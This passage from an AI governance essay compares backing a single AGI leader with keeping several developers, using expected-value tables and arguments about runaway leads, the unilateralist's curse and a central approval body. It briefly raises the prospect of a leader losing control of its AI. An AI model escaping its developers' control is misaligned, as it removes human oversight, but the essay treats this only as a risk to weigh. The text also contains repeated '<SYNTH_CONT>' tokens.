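Supporters of a single leader can reasonably reply that keeping several actors may not be possible for long. Training could become too expensive for more than one project, AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one, or governments could take over development for security reasons. Refusing to back anyone would then leave the choice of leader to chance or to the least scrupulous actor.

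The reply changes the calculation. Let k be the chance that one actor comes to lead even if nobody backs a leader, and q the chance that it is the right one. With the earlier values, the break-even probability becomes

kq + (1 − k) × 2/3.

| Chance that someone leads anyway | Break-even if the right actor then leads half the time | Break-even if it then leads 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
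| 50% | 58% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 30% |

If one actor is certain to lead, any policy that improves the right actor's chances is worthwhile, other things being equal. This argument is strong for someone sure of the premise, but it does not justify lengthening the lead of whoever happens to win. Some policies that strengthen American AI in general may do that.

Forethought doubts that high development costs would leave only one AGI developer rather than a few. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, a second project could take half the revenue and still make a profit. Antitrust law also works against monopolies, and governments can get the security benefits they want by contracting with several companies. Forethought takes the danger of a runaway lead more seriously, but thinks outside oversight and shared access could reduce it to a very low level.

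Being first may also be less decisive than the reply assumes. *Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of levels. A developer at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Followers can learn from the leader's models, which makes catching up easier than moving ahead. This argument is weaker if each new system finds much better algorithms for building the next, because the leader could then pass through many levels before others reached the first of them. But such rapid progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it wouldn't dominate its rivals.

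Some developer will always have the best model, so in that sense someone will lead regardless. But the lead matters here only if it is large enough to dominate, and current leads of a few months are little evidence that anyone will gain one that large. The chance of a dominant leader may still be high enough to justify preparing for one, for instance by agreeing now on who could inspect it.

### Several actors and the reckless one

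Keeping several actors works best if mistakes are correctable. If one company's management fails or one government becomes a dictatorship, others still have advanced AI to respond with. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single project is a single point of failure, so one accident or successful act of extortion could affect everything that depends on it. The main advantage of keeping several actors over backing a single leader is that it doesn't require knowing in advance which developer deserves trust.

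The essay warns that many actors might gain the ability to make biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks, that any of them could attempt a takeover, and that competition could trap them all in behaviour none of them wants. The least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone, however many others are cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the unilateralist's curse. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of which dismissed safety concerns. Most of them were probably nowhere near the frontier, but better algorithms make it cheaper to reach any given level of capability.

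As the urn argument implies, the danger grows quickly with the number of actors. Suppose each actor has an independent 7 percent chance of causing extinction, and the future is worth 0.8 if none does.

| Actors | Chance that none causes extinction | Value of several actors | Break-even for backing a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 0.69 | 82% |
| 4 | 75% | 0.60 | 66% |
| 8 | 56% | 0.45 | 41% |

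If there is a 68 percent chance that the right actor leads, a single leader is a worse choice than two actors, a marginal choice compared with four and a better choice than eight. The best number of actors is therefore probably small, because each extra developer adds another chance of disaster, but it has to be large enough for them to check one another.

Common rules could make more difference than removing an actor. If they cut each actor's risk from 7 to 3 percent, four actors would be worth 0.71, slightly more than two unregulated ones, and the break-even probability would rise to 85 percent. Forethought suggests requiring developers to get a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. That body would need enough power to stop the most reckless developer, so the wrong actor might try to control it. But it would need less trust than a single leader, because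 it could stop others from training a dangerous model even if it didn't own a powerful one itself.
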